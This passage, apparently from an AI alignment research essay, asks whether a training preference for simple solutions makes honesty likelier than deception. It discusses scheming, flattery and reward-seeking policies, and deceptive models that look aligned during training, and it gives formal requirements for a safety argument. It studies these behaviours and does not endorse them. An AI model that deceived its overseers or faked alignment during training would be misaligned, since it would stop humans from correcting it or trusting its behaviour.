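People could draw any of these conclusions from the evidence on shortcuts:

- A preference for simplicity does not guarantee the intended solution.
- A preference for simplicity usually favors an unintended solution.
- A preference for simplicity favors deception.

The evidence firmly supports the claim that simplicity bias does not guarantee the intended solution. One clear counterexample would be enough, and there are many in image classifiers and agents, along with theorems about small networks. Anyone who argues that a model will be honest because training prefers simple solutions therefore also has to show that honesty is the simple solution.

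The evidence does not show that simplicity usually favors unintended solutions. The way researchers choose their examples makes it impossible to tell how often it does, and measuring that would also require a defined set of tasks. Even a reliable figure for image classification would be a poor guide to honesty in language models, because they start with different concepts and learn from different data than image classifiers do.

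Shortcut experiments give even less support to the claim that simplicity favors deception. An unintended solution can be a habit of flattery, a wish for reward or a loose collection of narrow motives, so deception might be rare even if unintended solutions were common. Scheming also differs from a color rule in the understanding and computation it requires, which makes the color rule a poor analogy. The claim could still be true, but its support has to come from arguments about the length of the description needed to specify a goal, such as Hubinger's, and the color rule adds almost nothing to those arguments.

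### What a safety argument from simplicity would need

Suppose a developer wanted to argue that a model is safe because training prefers simple solutions. The argument would have to establish four things:

1. *A stated measure of simplicity.* It must rank policies without using information about which one training chose.
2. *Proof that training follows the measure.* This has to hold for the actual architecture, optimizer and starting model.
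3. *A comparison of the rival policies.* The honest policy has to be simpler than flattery, reward-seeking and scheming, and not only simpler than one of them.
4. *A large enough margin.* The difference has to outweigh errors in the measurement, chance variation between training runs and any advantage the rivals have in fitting the data.

In the notation of the crossover formula, with h for the honest policy, the third and fourth requirements together are

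L_b − L_h > N · (D_h − D_b) + m, for every rival policy b

where m is the safety margin in bits. If the policies fit equally well, the honest one needs a lead of only m bits. If the reward is flawed and a rival fits it better, the required lead grows with every training example.

The required margin m depends on how strongly training responds to complexity. Suppose the probability that training produces a policy were proportional to 2^(−L), where L is the policy's length in bits, and a million rivals (about 2²⁰) fit equally well. For the rivals together to be a thousand times less likely than the honest policy, each would have to be about 30 bits longer than it. If training responded to complexity only a tenth as strongly, the margin would have to be about 300 bits.

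Researchers have met parts of these requirements in small systems. Marty and colleagues specified a measure and showed that it predicted which feature small networks would use. Elliott and colleagues give a measure that applies to policies and prove that their idealized learner follows it, provided that no episode can turn out better than the best policy's average from the same starting point. They describe working out exactly how this learner relates to SGD as an open challenge.

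Their measurements also show how hard it would be to establish a margin. Among the models that had learned to go straight to the cheese, the estimated complexity had a standard deviation of 85, so measuring one model of each kind could easily miss a difference of 50. The estimates also fell gradually late in training, while the policy hardly changed. Evidently the same behavior can be implemented in simpler or more complex ways, and presumably the same goal can too.

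Nobody has even made this comparison for honesty and deception. The closest work is on emergent misalignment, where Soligo and colleagues compared a narrow harmful solution with a general one, but researchers disagree about what they are measuring. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says the reason narrow training has such broad effects is still contested. It also cites findings that the usual results change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that they don't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. *An Emergent Mirage* says there is only limited evidence of a stable internal sign of the change. These models at least behave differently from aligned ones, whereas a deceptive model would behave like an aligned one during training.

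Researchers could deliberately train a deceptive model and measure its complexity. But this would give only an upper limit on the complexity of the simplest deceptive model, because ordinary training might find a simpler one. A safety argument needs a lower limit that holds for every dangerous alternative, including those nobody has thought of, and no known method provides such a limit for a large network.
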